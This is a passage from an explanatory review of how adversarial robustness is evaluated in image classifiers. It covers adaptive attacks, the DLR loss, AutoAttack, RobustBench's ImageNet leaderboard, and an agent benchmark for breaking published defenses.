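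Dividing all the scores by a large constant, which had broken an earlier defense with similar scores, only lowered accuracy from 24% to 18%. Tramèr and colleagues then dropped cross-entropy and moved the features directly toward the center of a wrong class *t*:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\|g(x+\delta)-\mu_t\|_2^2$$

The gradient of this loss contains no probabilities and is proportional to the remaining distance from the target center, so it does not vanish merely because the network is confident. The attack targeted each wrong class in turn, and success on any of them counted. Accuracy fell below 0.5% at a perturbation size of about 8/255.

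A loss that is easy to optimize can also be the wrong one for an attack. Another of the defenses had a separate detector for each class and predicted the class with the highest score. Its designers' attack tried to raise the highest score among the wrong classes. If the correct class scores 5 and the best wrong class scores 3, an attack that raises these scores to 8 and 6 doubles its objective without changing the prediction. Tramèr and colleagues instead raised one wrong class's score relative to all the others, again trying every wrong class, and cut the defense's accuracy from 55% to 37%. They had initially expected this defense to withstand attack because its designers seemed to have done everything right.

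### Imbalanced gradients

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Imbalanced Gradients*, describe a related failure in which the loss does represent the attacker's goal but its gradient leads the wrong way. The margin loss, *z*ₘₐₓ − *z*ᵧ, is the score of the best wrong class minus that of the correct class. Its gradient has two parts:

$$\nabla_x(z_{max}-z_y)=\nabla_x z_{max}+\nabla_x(-z_y)$$

Suppose an attacker can move a single input value up or down. Moving it up lowers the correct class's score by 3 per unit and the wrong class's score by 1, so the wrong class gains 2 per unit on the correct class, and the attack moves up. If the correct class's score soon levels off, the attack reaches the edge of its budget without causing an error. Moving down might have succeeded because the wrong class's score keeps rising in that direction, but the attack didn't try it because the correct class's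 score contributed more to the initial gradient.

Their margin decomposition attack uses only one of the margin's two parts for the first 20 of its 100 steps, switching parts with each restart. It uses the full margin for the other 80. They tested it on 17 adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255, and for six of them accuracy was more than two points lower than under the best other single untargeted attack. The table shows four of these six and a network with standard adversarial training.

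| Training method | PGD | Margin decomposition | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial interpolation | 73.1% | 45.1% | 36.5% |
| Feature scattering | 69.4% | 42.2% | 36.7% |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 61.2% | 39.4% | 36.6% |
| Sensible adversarial training | 60.6% | 39.9% | 34.2% |
| Standard adversarial training | 45.3% | 44.7% | 44.5% |

Standard adversarial training looks worst of the five under PGD and best under AutoAttack. The PGD test was fairly thorough, with 100 steps and five restarts.

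The usual checks for gradient masking found no problem with the adversarial interpolation network. PGD succeeded more often than a one-step attack (27.5% against 23.1%), and more often than SPSA and transfer attacks. Random sampling found no adversarial examples that PGD had missed, and PGD always succeeded when the perturbation size was unlimited. Accuracy was still 70.7% after 400 steps with 100 restarts. The checks are meant to detect when an attack cannot follow the gradient, but here the attack could follow it, and the gradient led in an unhelpful direction. SPSA estimates the slope of the same combined loss, so it tends to move in the same direction. When Ma and colleagues gave SPSA their two-stage loss, its success rate rose from 24.8% to 40.3%.

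Ma and colleagues traced part of the problem to label smoothing, which trains a network to give some probability to every wrong class. This encourages similar scores for the wrong classes and weakens the gradient of the highest-scoring one. Adding label smoothing to standard adversarial training raised accuracy under PGD from 45.3% to 51.2%, but under margin decomposition it left accuracy almost unchanged, at 44.5% compared with 44.7%. Wang and Zhang's bilateral adversarial training also moves probability to wrong labels. Their ImageNet results may be too high for the same reason, although Ma and colleagues tested only the CIFAR-10 version.

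Imbalanced gradients matter much less when a tester already combines several different attacks. Ma and colleagues' own combination of four attacks, built around margin decomposition, lowered accuracy by at most 0.4 points more than AutoAttack did.

### Testing the attack itself

Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, proposed planting an adversarial example and checking whether an attack finds it. This tests the attack more directly than looking for signs that it has failed.

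For each test image, the tester draws some random points well inside the perturbation budget and others exactly at its edge. They then replace only the last layer of the defended network with a new one trained to separate the two groups. If it separates them perfectly, each point at the edge is an adversarial example for the new network, because its label differs from the original image's. The tester then runs the original attack on this network. They also try about as many random guesses as the attack has steps, to make sure these adversarial examples are not too easy to find.

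The original evaluations of 11 of 13 published defenses failed this test. Other researchers had already broken nine of the 11, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the remaining two with stronger attacks. A failed test shows only that the evaluation was too weak to support the claim of robustness, since a robust defense can also be poorly evaluated.

### Can language models do the re-testing?

Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". According to *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), a person usually wrote attack code for the particular defense, and a computer then ran it. This work was slow. The 2019 checklist reports that Athalye and colleagues spent five times as long reimplementing defenses as attacking them, and that only about one paper re-evaluated existing defenses for every ten that proposed new ones.

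Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, tested whether language-model agents could adapt attacks to defenses in place of a person. They collected 51 implementations of image defenses from 46 papers and added 24 from a 2020 self-study course, for which Carlini and Kurakin had rewritten published defenses as clear teaching exercises. For each defense, the agent receives the code and 1,000 images, which it must alter within a fixed budget (8/255 for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet). Any wrong label counts, and the attack can take any number of steps. It succeeds if it cuts accuracy to less than half its original value.

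The agent gets the defense running, makes it differentiable, tries a one-step attack and then extends the attack to many steps. In the first round of tests, the best agent on the published code used Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It got 31 of the 51 defenses running, made 22 differentiable, succeeded with a one-step attack on 13 and finally broke 11. It never found the right correction for misleading gradients. No agent broke any of the 16 defenses written for an old version of the TensorFlow library, mostly because the models kept calling functions that this version did not have.

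The final version of *AutoAdvExBench*, from July 2025, includes a newer model and a combination of several agents.

| Agent | Teaching exercises broken | Published code broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (first version) | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 did about equally well on the exercises, but Opus 4 broke more than twice as many defenses in their published form, so much of the difficulty is in handling messy research code. First-round attacks cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defense, so an agent that finds even a third of the broken defenses could save researchers a lot of work. These models date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, and current ones would probably do better.

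A score of 100% may be impossible, because some of the defenses could be robust enough that no attack halves their accuracy. Adversarial training is the most likely candidate. In May 2026, *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* still listed it as holding up under adaptive attacks, but noted that it scales poorly to larger models, lowers accuracy on unchanged images and does not transfer between threat models. An agent's failed attack is also weak evidence that a defense works, since the agent may never have got the code to run.

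## AutoAttack and RobustBench: a fixed untargeted test

Adapting an attack to each new defense takes skill and time, so few defenses get such a test from an outsider. In 2020, Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein introduced an easier first check, AutoAttack, in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*. It runs the same four attacks with the same settings on every network, so the tester cannot choose too few steps, a poor step size or an easy goal. Croce and Hein recommended AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defense and did not claim it was the strongest possible attack.

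### A step size that adjusts itself

Ordinary PGD keeps one step size throughout, and the best choice varies from network to network. Croce and Hein's version, Auto-PGD, starts with steps of 2ε, enough to carry a pixel value from one edge of the allowed range to the other, and shortens them when progress slows. Each move also continues part of the previous one:

$$u_{k+1} = \Pi_{\epsilon}\left(x_k + \eta_k \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x_k, y))\right)$$

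$$x_{k+1} = \Pi_{\epsilon}\left(x_k + 0.75\,(u_{k+1}-x_k) + 0.25\,(x_k - x_{k-1})\right)$$

Here η is the current step size. In a run of 100 steps, the attack decides whether to halve it at reviews after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last review raised the loss. It also halves it if the highest loss found so far has not improved since the last review and the step size was not halved at that review. After halving, the attack continues from the image with the highest loss. At 4/255, the steps start at eight pixel levels and reach one level after three halvings.

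Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with fixed-step PGD on 43 networks, mostly for CIFAR-10 and MNIST. On average, accuracy was 0.8 to 1.9 points lower under Auto-PGD than under the best fixed-step version, depending on the loss. The choice of loss mattered more. Average accuracy under Auto-PGD was 54.0% with cross-entropy and 48.5% with a new loss Croce and Hein designed.

### A loss that ignores the scale of the scores

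The new loss is the difference of logits ratio, or DLR. If *z*₍₁₎ is the highest class score, *z*₍₃₎ the third highest and *z*ᵧ the score of the correct class, then

$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y) = -\,\frac{z_y - \max_{i\neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

Suppose the correct class scores 9 and the next two score 7 and 4. The loss is −(9 − 7)/(9 − 4), or −0.4. Multiplying every score by 100 gives −200/500, which is still −0.4. Adding the same number to every score also leaves the loss unchanged, because the formula uses only differences between scores. The network predicts the same class in all these cases, so it should be equally hard to fool.

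Cross-entropy lacks this property. With scores of 9, 7 and 4, the correct class has a probability of about 88%. With scores of 900, 700 and 400, it is so close to 1 that the gradient rounds to zero, which is the problem described earlier. One CIFAR-10 network was 81.3% accurate without an attack. Its accuracy fell to 79.7% under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy and to 41.2% under a targeted version with the DLR loss.

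The denominator uses the third-highest score for a reason. For a correctly classified image, the highest score minus the second highest is the same as the numerator, so the loss would always be −1 and the attack would have no slope to climb. The targeted version, which aims at a class *t*, needs one more change:

$$\mathrm{DLR}_t(x,y) = -\,\frac{z_y - z_t}{z_{(1)} - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(z_{(3)}+z_{(4)}\right)}$$

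If the target ranked third, the original denominator would cancel the numerator in the same way. Averaging the third and fourth scores prevents this.

### The other two attacks and the scoring rule

FAB, short for fast adaptive boundary, looks for the smallest change that causes an error rather than the highest loss within a fixed limit. At each step, it approximates the boundary between the correct class and a target class as flat to find a small change that would cross it. If the smallest change it finds is 3/255, the image counts as broken at a limit of 4/255 but not at 2/255.

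Square Attack changes random patches of the image and needs no gradients. It had already exposed the weakness of two logit methods, and AutoAttack includes it mainly for networks whose gradients mislead the other three attacks.

| Attack, in order | Aim | Effort per image |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD with cross-entropy | Any wrong class | 100 steps |
| Auto-PGD with DLR | Nine wrong classes in turn | 9 runs of 100 steps |
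| FAB | Nine wrong classes in turn | 9 runs of 100 steps |
| Square Attack | Any wrong class | 5,000 queries |

Each attack runs only on the images that the earlier ones failed to make the network mislabel. An image counts as correct only if the network still labels it correctly after all four attacks. This is the image-by-image rule from the 2019 checklist.

### Targeted attacks in an untargeted test

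AutoAttack is an untargeted test because it counts any wrong label as an error, whichever class the attack aimed at. Two of its attacks are targeted because aiming at particular classes is a good way to search for errors.

Kannan et al. and Xie et al. also reported accuracy, which counts any error, but each of their attacks targeted one random class. AutoAttack targets the nine wrong classes that score highest on the unchanged image. These are a small share of ImageNet's 999 wrong classes, but they are probably the easiest to reach. In the earlier example of an image with three reachable classes, nine random targets would almost always miss all three. A thorough attack on the nine highest-scoring wrong classes will succeed if they include at least one of the three.

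Croce and Hein compared targeted and untargeted versions of the DLR attack. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the targeted version reduced accuracy further in 35 of 36 cases. For an ImageNet ResNet-50 at 4/255, it reduced accuracy to 27.7%, compared with 32.0% for the untargeted version. The largest gap, on a CIFAR-10 network, was 12.5 points. The comparison somewhat favored the targeted version because it had nine runs per image and the untargeted version had five. On MNIST, the untargeted version usually did slightly better.

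Targets also make FAB more practical, because its untargeted version needs the gradient of every class score at every step, which takes too much time and memory with 1,000 classes.

More recent work suggests that much of the gap between the two versions comes from how well each one searches. In *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD*, Al-Najjar and Jelasity (2026) start an untargeted attack with cross-entropy and then switch to DLR, after a few steps that push the image away from its tenth-ranked class. On Tiny ImageNet at 8/255, this reduced accuracy to 31.40% in 648 seconds. The targeted attack reduced it to 31.28% but took 3,294 seconds, while the ordinary untargeted DLR attack reduced it to 32.52% in about the same time as the hybrid. They did not test full-size ImageNet, which has many more classes and could give a different result.

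### Results on 49 networks

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 networks from recent papers. For all but one, they measured lower accuracy than the papers had reported, by more than 10 points for 13 networks and more than 30 for eight. The exception was a CIFAR-10 network that Qin and colleagues had trained with their local linearity method. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 52.84%, 0.03 points higher than Qin and colleagues had measured with an attack that used 180 restarts of 200 steps each.

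Only two of the 49 were ImageNet networks, both adversarially trained ResNet-50s from the Robustness library. The comparison did not include the early ImageNet defenses. The table shows results for those two networks, on 1,000 validation images, and for three CIFAR-10 networks on which individual attacks failed badly.

| Network | No attack | Claimed | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | FAB | Square Attack | All four |
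|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet ResNet-50, 4/255 | 63.4% | 33.4% | 31.0% | 27.7% | 28.4% | 46.8% | 27.6% |
| ImageNet ResNet-50, L2 budget of 3 | 55.3% | 35.1% | 31.5% | 28.3% | 28.5% | 46.6% | 28.3% |
| CIFAR-10, fixed class centers | 93.5% | 31.4% | 89.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 35.8% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, Jacobian regularization | 93.8% | 15.5% | 2.1% | 0.5% | 58.1% | 71.4% | 0.3% |
| CIFAR-10, k-winners-take-all | 79.3% | 52.4% | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% |

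The second row uses an L2 budget. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, this limits the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A budget of 3 lets the attacker change every value in a 224 by 224 image by about two levels, or 1% of the values by about 20 levels.

The ImageNet claims were too high by 5.8 and 6.8 points. Sampling error with 1,000 images is about 2.8 points, so it probably does not explain these gaps. On both networks, targeted DLR alone broke almost all the images that the four attacks broke together. On the first network, the other three attacks together broke only one more image in 1,000.

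The CIFAR-10 rows show why the test needs several attacks. The class-center defense from the previous section produces scores so far apart that the cross-entropy gradient vanishes, and the attack using that gradient broke almost nothing. The DLR attack broke every image without being adapted to the defense. K-winners-take-all keeps only the largest values in each layer and zeroes the rest, which makes the network's output jump as the image changes. FAB found no adversarial examples against this defense, while Square Attack, which uses no gradients, did best.

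Targeted DLR was the most dependable of the four attacks. It came within 12 points of the best single attack on every network, while each of the others fell short by 59 points or more on at least one.

### The ImageNet leaderboard

RobustBench's ImageNet leaderboard allows L-infinity changes of up to 4/255 and uses the fixed set of 5,000 validation images mentioned earlier. *Revisiting adapters with adversarial training* (2022) calls untargeted attacks at this budget the most common setup for ImageNet models.

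Croce and colleagues accept only networks that have usable gradients, give the same output every time and do not run an optimization while classifying an image. Defenses that break these rules often make attacks harder without making the network much more robust. Several defenses that Uesato and colleagues broke would probably be ineligible, including JPEG compression, which rounds values, and random resizing and padding.

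Each entry also needs a public paper and a copy of the trained model, so that the organizers can run the test themselves. They may temporarily list a model based on the researchers' own AutoAttack result, but they mark it as unverified. Nobody outside the original group could test the logit-pairing network behind the 27.9% figure, so under these rules it could not have stayed on the leaderboard.

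AutoAttack warns the tester when Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond the gradient-based attacks, or more than ten of the 5,000 ImageNet images. Such a result suggests gradient masking. When Croce and colleagues published their paper, k-winners-take-all was the only entry with this warning. AutoAttack had shown that the defense's original claim of 52.4% accuracy was wrong, but its own figure of 18.5% was still much too high. Restarting Square Attack 30 times cut the defense's accuracy to 7.4%, and Tramèr and colleagues' adaptive attack had left another network with the same kind of defense at 0.16%.

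If another attack, such as an adaptive one, lowers a model's accuracy further than AutoAttack does, the leaderboard gives the lowest known figure in a separate column. RobustBench describes AutoAttack and adaptive attacks as complementary and invites outsiders to submit their own results.

### The leaders in 2026

The leading model depends on which accuracy column is used. *VanillaBench* ranked MeanSparse first by AutoAttack alone in July 2026, with 62.12%, but the model ranks third by the lowest known accuracy. Amini and colleagues (2024) made MeanSparse by altering a network that others had already trained. The table comes from a copy of RobustBench's model list that Ecosyste.ms, a service that tracks open-source software, stored in February 2026.

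The other papers behind the leading models are *MIMIR* by Xu and colleagues (2023), *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* by Liu and colleagues (2023), and *MixedNUTS* by Bai and colleagues (2024).

| Model | Architecture | No attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIR | Swin-L | 78.62% | 59.68% |
| Liu and colleagues | Swin-L | 78.92% | 59.56% |
| MeanSparse | Swin-L | 78.80% | 58.92% |
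| MixedNUTS | ConvNeXtV2-L and Swin-L | 81.48% | 58.50% |
| Liu and colleagues | ConvNeXt-L | 78.02% | 58.48% |

The model list seems to give the lower figure when there are two. For one CIFAR-10 network, it gives 58.50%, measured under a wider set of attacks, rather than the 58.63% measured under AutoAttack, according to a copy of the leaderboard in *Initial Query*, a page on Nicholas Carlini's website.

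Swin-L is a vision transformer, which processes an image as a grid of patches, and ConvNeXt-L is a modern convolutional network. Both have almost 200 million parameters. Liu and colleagues trained their versions of both against a three-step PGD attack at 4/255. MIMIR adds an earlier training stage that teaches the network to fill in hidden parts of images. MixedNUTS combines a robust network with an ordinary one, which helps explain why it has the highest accuracy on unattacked images. Three leaderboard models build on the two networks from Liu and colleagues, so there are fewer independent efforts at the top of the table than there seem to be.

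Extra training data contributed little to these results. VanillaBench counts 29 of the 30 robust ImageNet models as using none, so at most one of the five in the table used any.

These results can't be used to measure progress since feature denoising's 42.6%, which came from random-target attacks with four times the perturbation budget. Comparisons within the leaderboard are sounder because the models are tested on the same images with the same attacks. The 2019 ResNet-50 from the Robustness library keeps 29.22% accuracy, about half of what the leaders keep. The ResNet-50 from *Fast is better than free* keeps 26.24%, compared with the 30.2% that Wong and colleagues measured using 50-step PGD with ten restarts. Larger networks and longer training probably account for much of the rise since 2019.

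*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) lists 62.3% under AutoAttack for the Swin-L from Liu and colleagues, measured on a different sample of 1,000 images. That result would put the model first in the table by a wide margin, but the gap to 59.56% is within the result's sampling error.

The leaderboard is also out of date. It grew from six ImageNet entries in 2021 to 30 in July 2026, but the newest dated from 2024. The February 2026 list has no model from *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, a 2024 paper on adversarial training with larger models and more data. ImageNet models more robust than those listed may well exist.

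### Fitting a defense to the test

Researchers can run AutoAttack repeatedly and keep the version of their defense that scores best. Over time, this could favor networks that happen to resist AutoAttack's four attacks over networks that are more robust. In 2018, Uesato and colleagues warned about the same problem with weak attacks.

MeanSparse may be a mild example. It changes a trained network to remove small deviations of a feature from its average. This could remove the effect of a perturbation, but it could also remove the gradient that an attack needs. Under AutoAttack, MeanSparse seemed to add 2.6 points to the accuracy of Liu and colleagues' Swin-L. The lower figure of 58.92%, presumably from an attack better suited to the defense, is 0.6 points below the original network's accuracy, so the network remained about as robust as before but no more so.

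Croce and colleagues' main safeguard is the column for other attacks, which corrected the ranking here but works only if someone runs those attacks. They themselves criticized RobustML, an earlier site that collected outside evaluations, because the community did not submit them often enough. They do guarantee that they test every entry with AutoAttack, and they plan to replace it if a better standard attack appears that takes similar compute.

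The warning about Square Attack helps only in some cases. A defense that obstructs all four attacks equally would not trigger it.

Attacks can also overfit. Researchers had tested new attacks so often on the same two well-known defenses that some attacks may have become specialized to them. RobustBench makes broader testing easy by letting attack designers download dozens of robust networks.

### Randomized and purifying defenses

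AutoAttack's standard settings assume that a network gives the same answer each time it sees the same image. If a defense adds randomness, gradients become less reliable, and an adversarial image that works once may fail on a second try. FAB is affected most because it stops very close to the decision boundary, where a slight random change can restore the correct label.

Croce and Hein made a separate version of AutoAttack for randomized defenses. It averages 20 gradients at each step, leaves FAB out and measures accuracy over five runs. They used it for three of their nine tests, all on CIFAR-10. In the other six, the randomness had little effect, so they built the adversarial images with the standard attacks, including FAB. Measured accuracy was lower than reported in all nine tests, and by more than 10 points in seven. One defense, which deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image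 before classifying it, fell from 52.8% to 26.3%.

These drops show that AutoAttack can expose false claims about randomized defenses, but not that it finds their true accuracy. For this reason, RobustBench excludes randomized defenses. It also excludes defenses that purify an image by running an optimization before classifying it, because attacking them is very difficult or takes a lot of computation.

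Croce and colleagues accept that the restrictions may bias the leaderboard, and say they would lift them if a reliable standard test became available. They argue that a ranking of fewer defenses is more useful than one with badly inflated entries. That seems right for a leaderboard, but it means readers can't infer from a defense's absence whether it works.

### Changes to images outside the budget

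An attacker does not have to stay within an L-infinity limit. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019), Kang, Sun and colleagues built attacks that optimize other kinds of change, including artificial fog, snow and JPEG artifacts. They found that existing ImageNet defenses gave little protection against kinds of attack not used in training.

Adversarially trained networks can do poorly even on fog that hasn't been optimized to fool them. In an example from Croce and colleagues, an ordinary CIFAR-10 network classified 74.4% of heavily fogged images correctly, while three adversarially trained networks classified only 38.8%, 31.1% and 22.0% correctly. Fog is an unfavorable case, because adversarial training helps against common image corruptions on average.

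Robustness also carries over only partly from one norm, or way of measuring the size of a change, to another. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten leading CIFAR-10 models and reported an average gap of 23.5 points between their usual accuracy and their worst-case accuracy across several norms. RobustBench has an ImageNet leaderboard for common corruptions but none for L2.

Croce and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They call robustness to small perturbations "necessary but not sufficient" and warn that a good score does not guarantee safety in real use. Using a single budget and norm makes the results comparable. Covering more threat models would require more leaderboards, which they plan to add.

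Reznik and colleagues studied images much further from ordinary photographs. They used an image generator to produce 1,008 pictures on which two robust ImageNet networks disagreed. For example, one network might rate "lion" more likely and the other "golden retriever". Sixty people then chose between the two labels. The four networks used to make the pictures agreed with people about half the time, but the design guaranteed an average near 50% because each person's answer matched exactly one network in the pair.

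The results for 17 other RobustBench models are more informative, because those models were not used to make the pictures. The models agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time.
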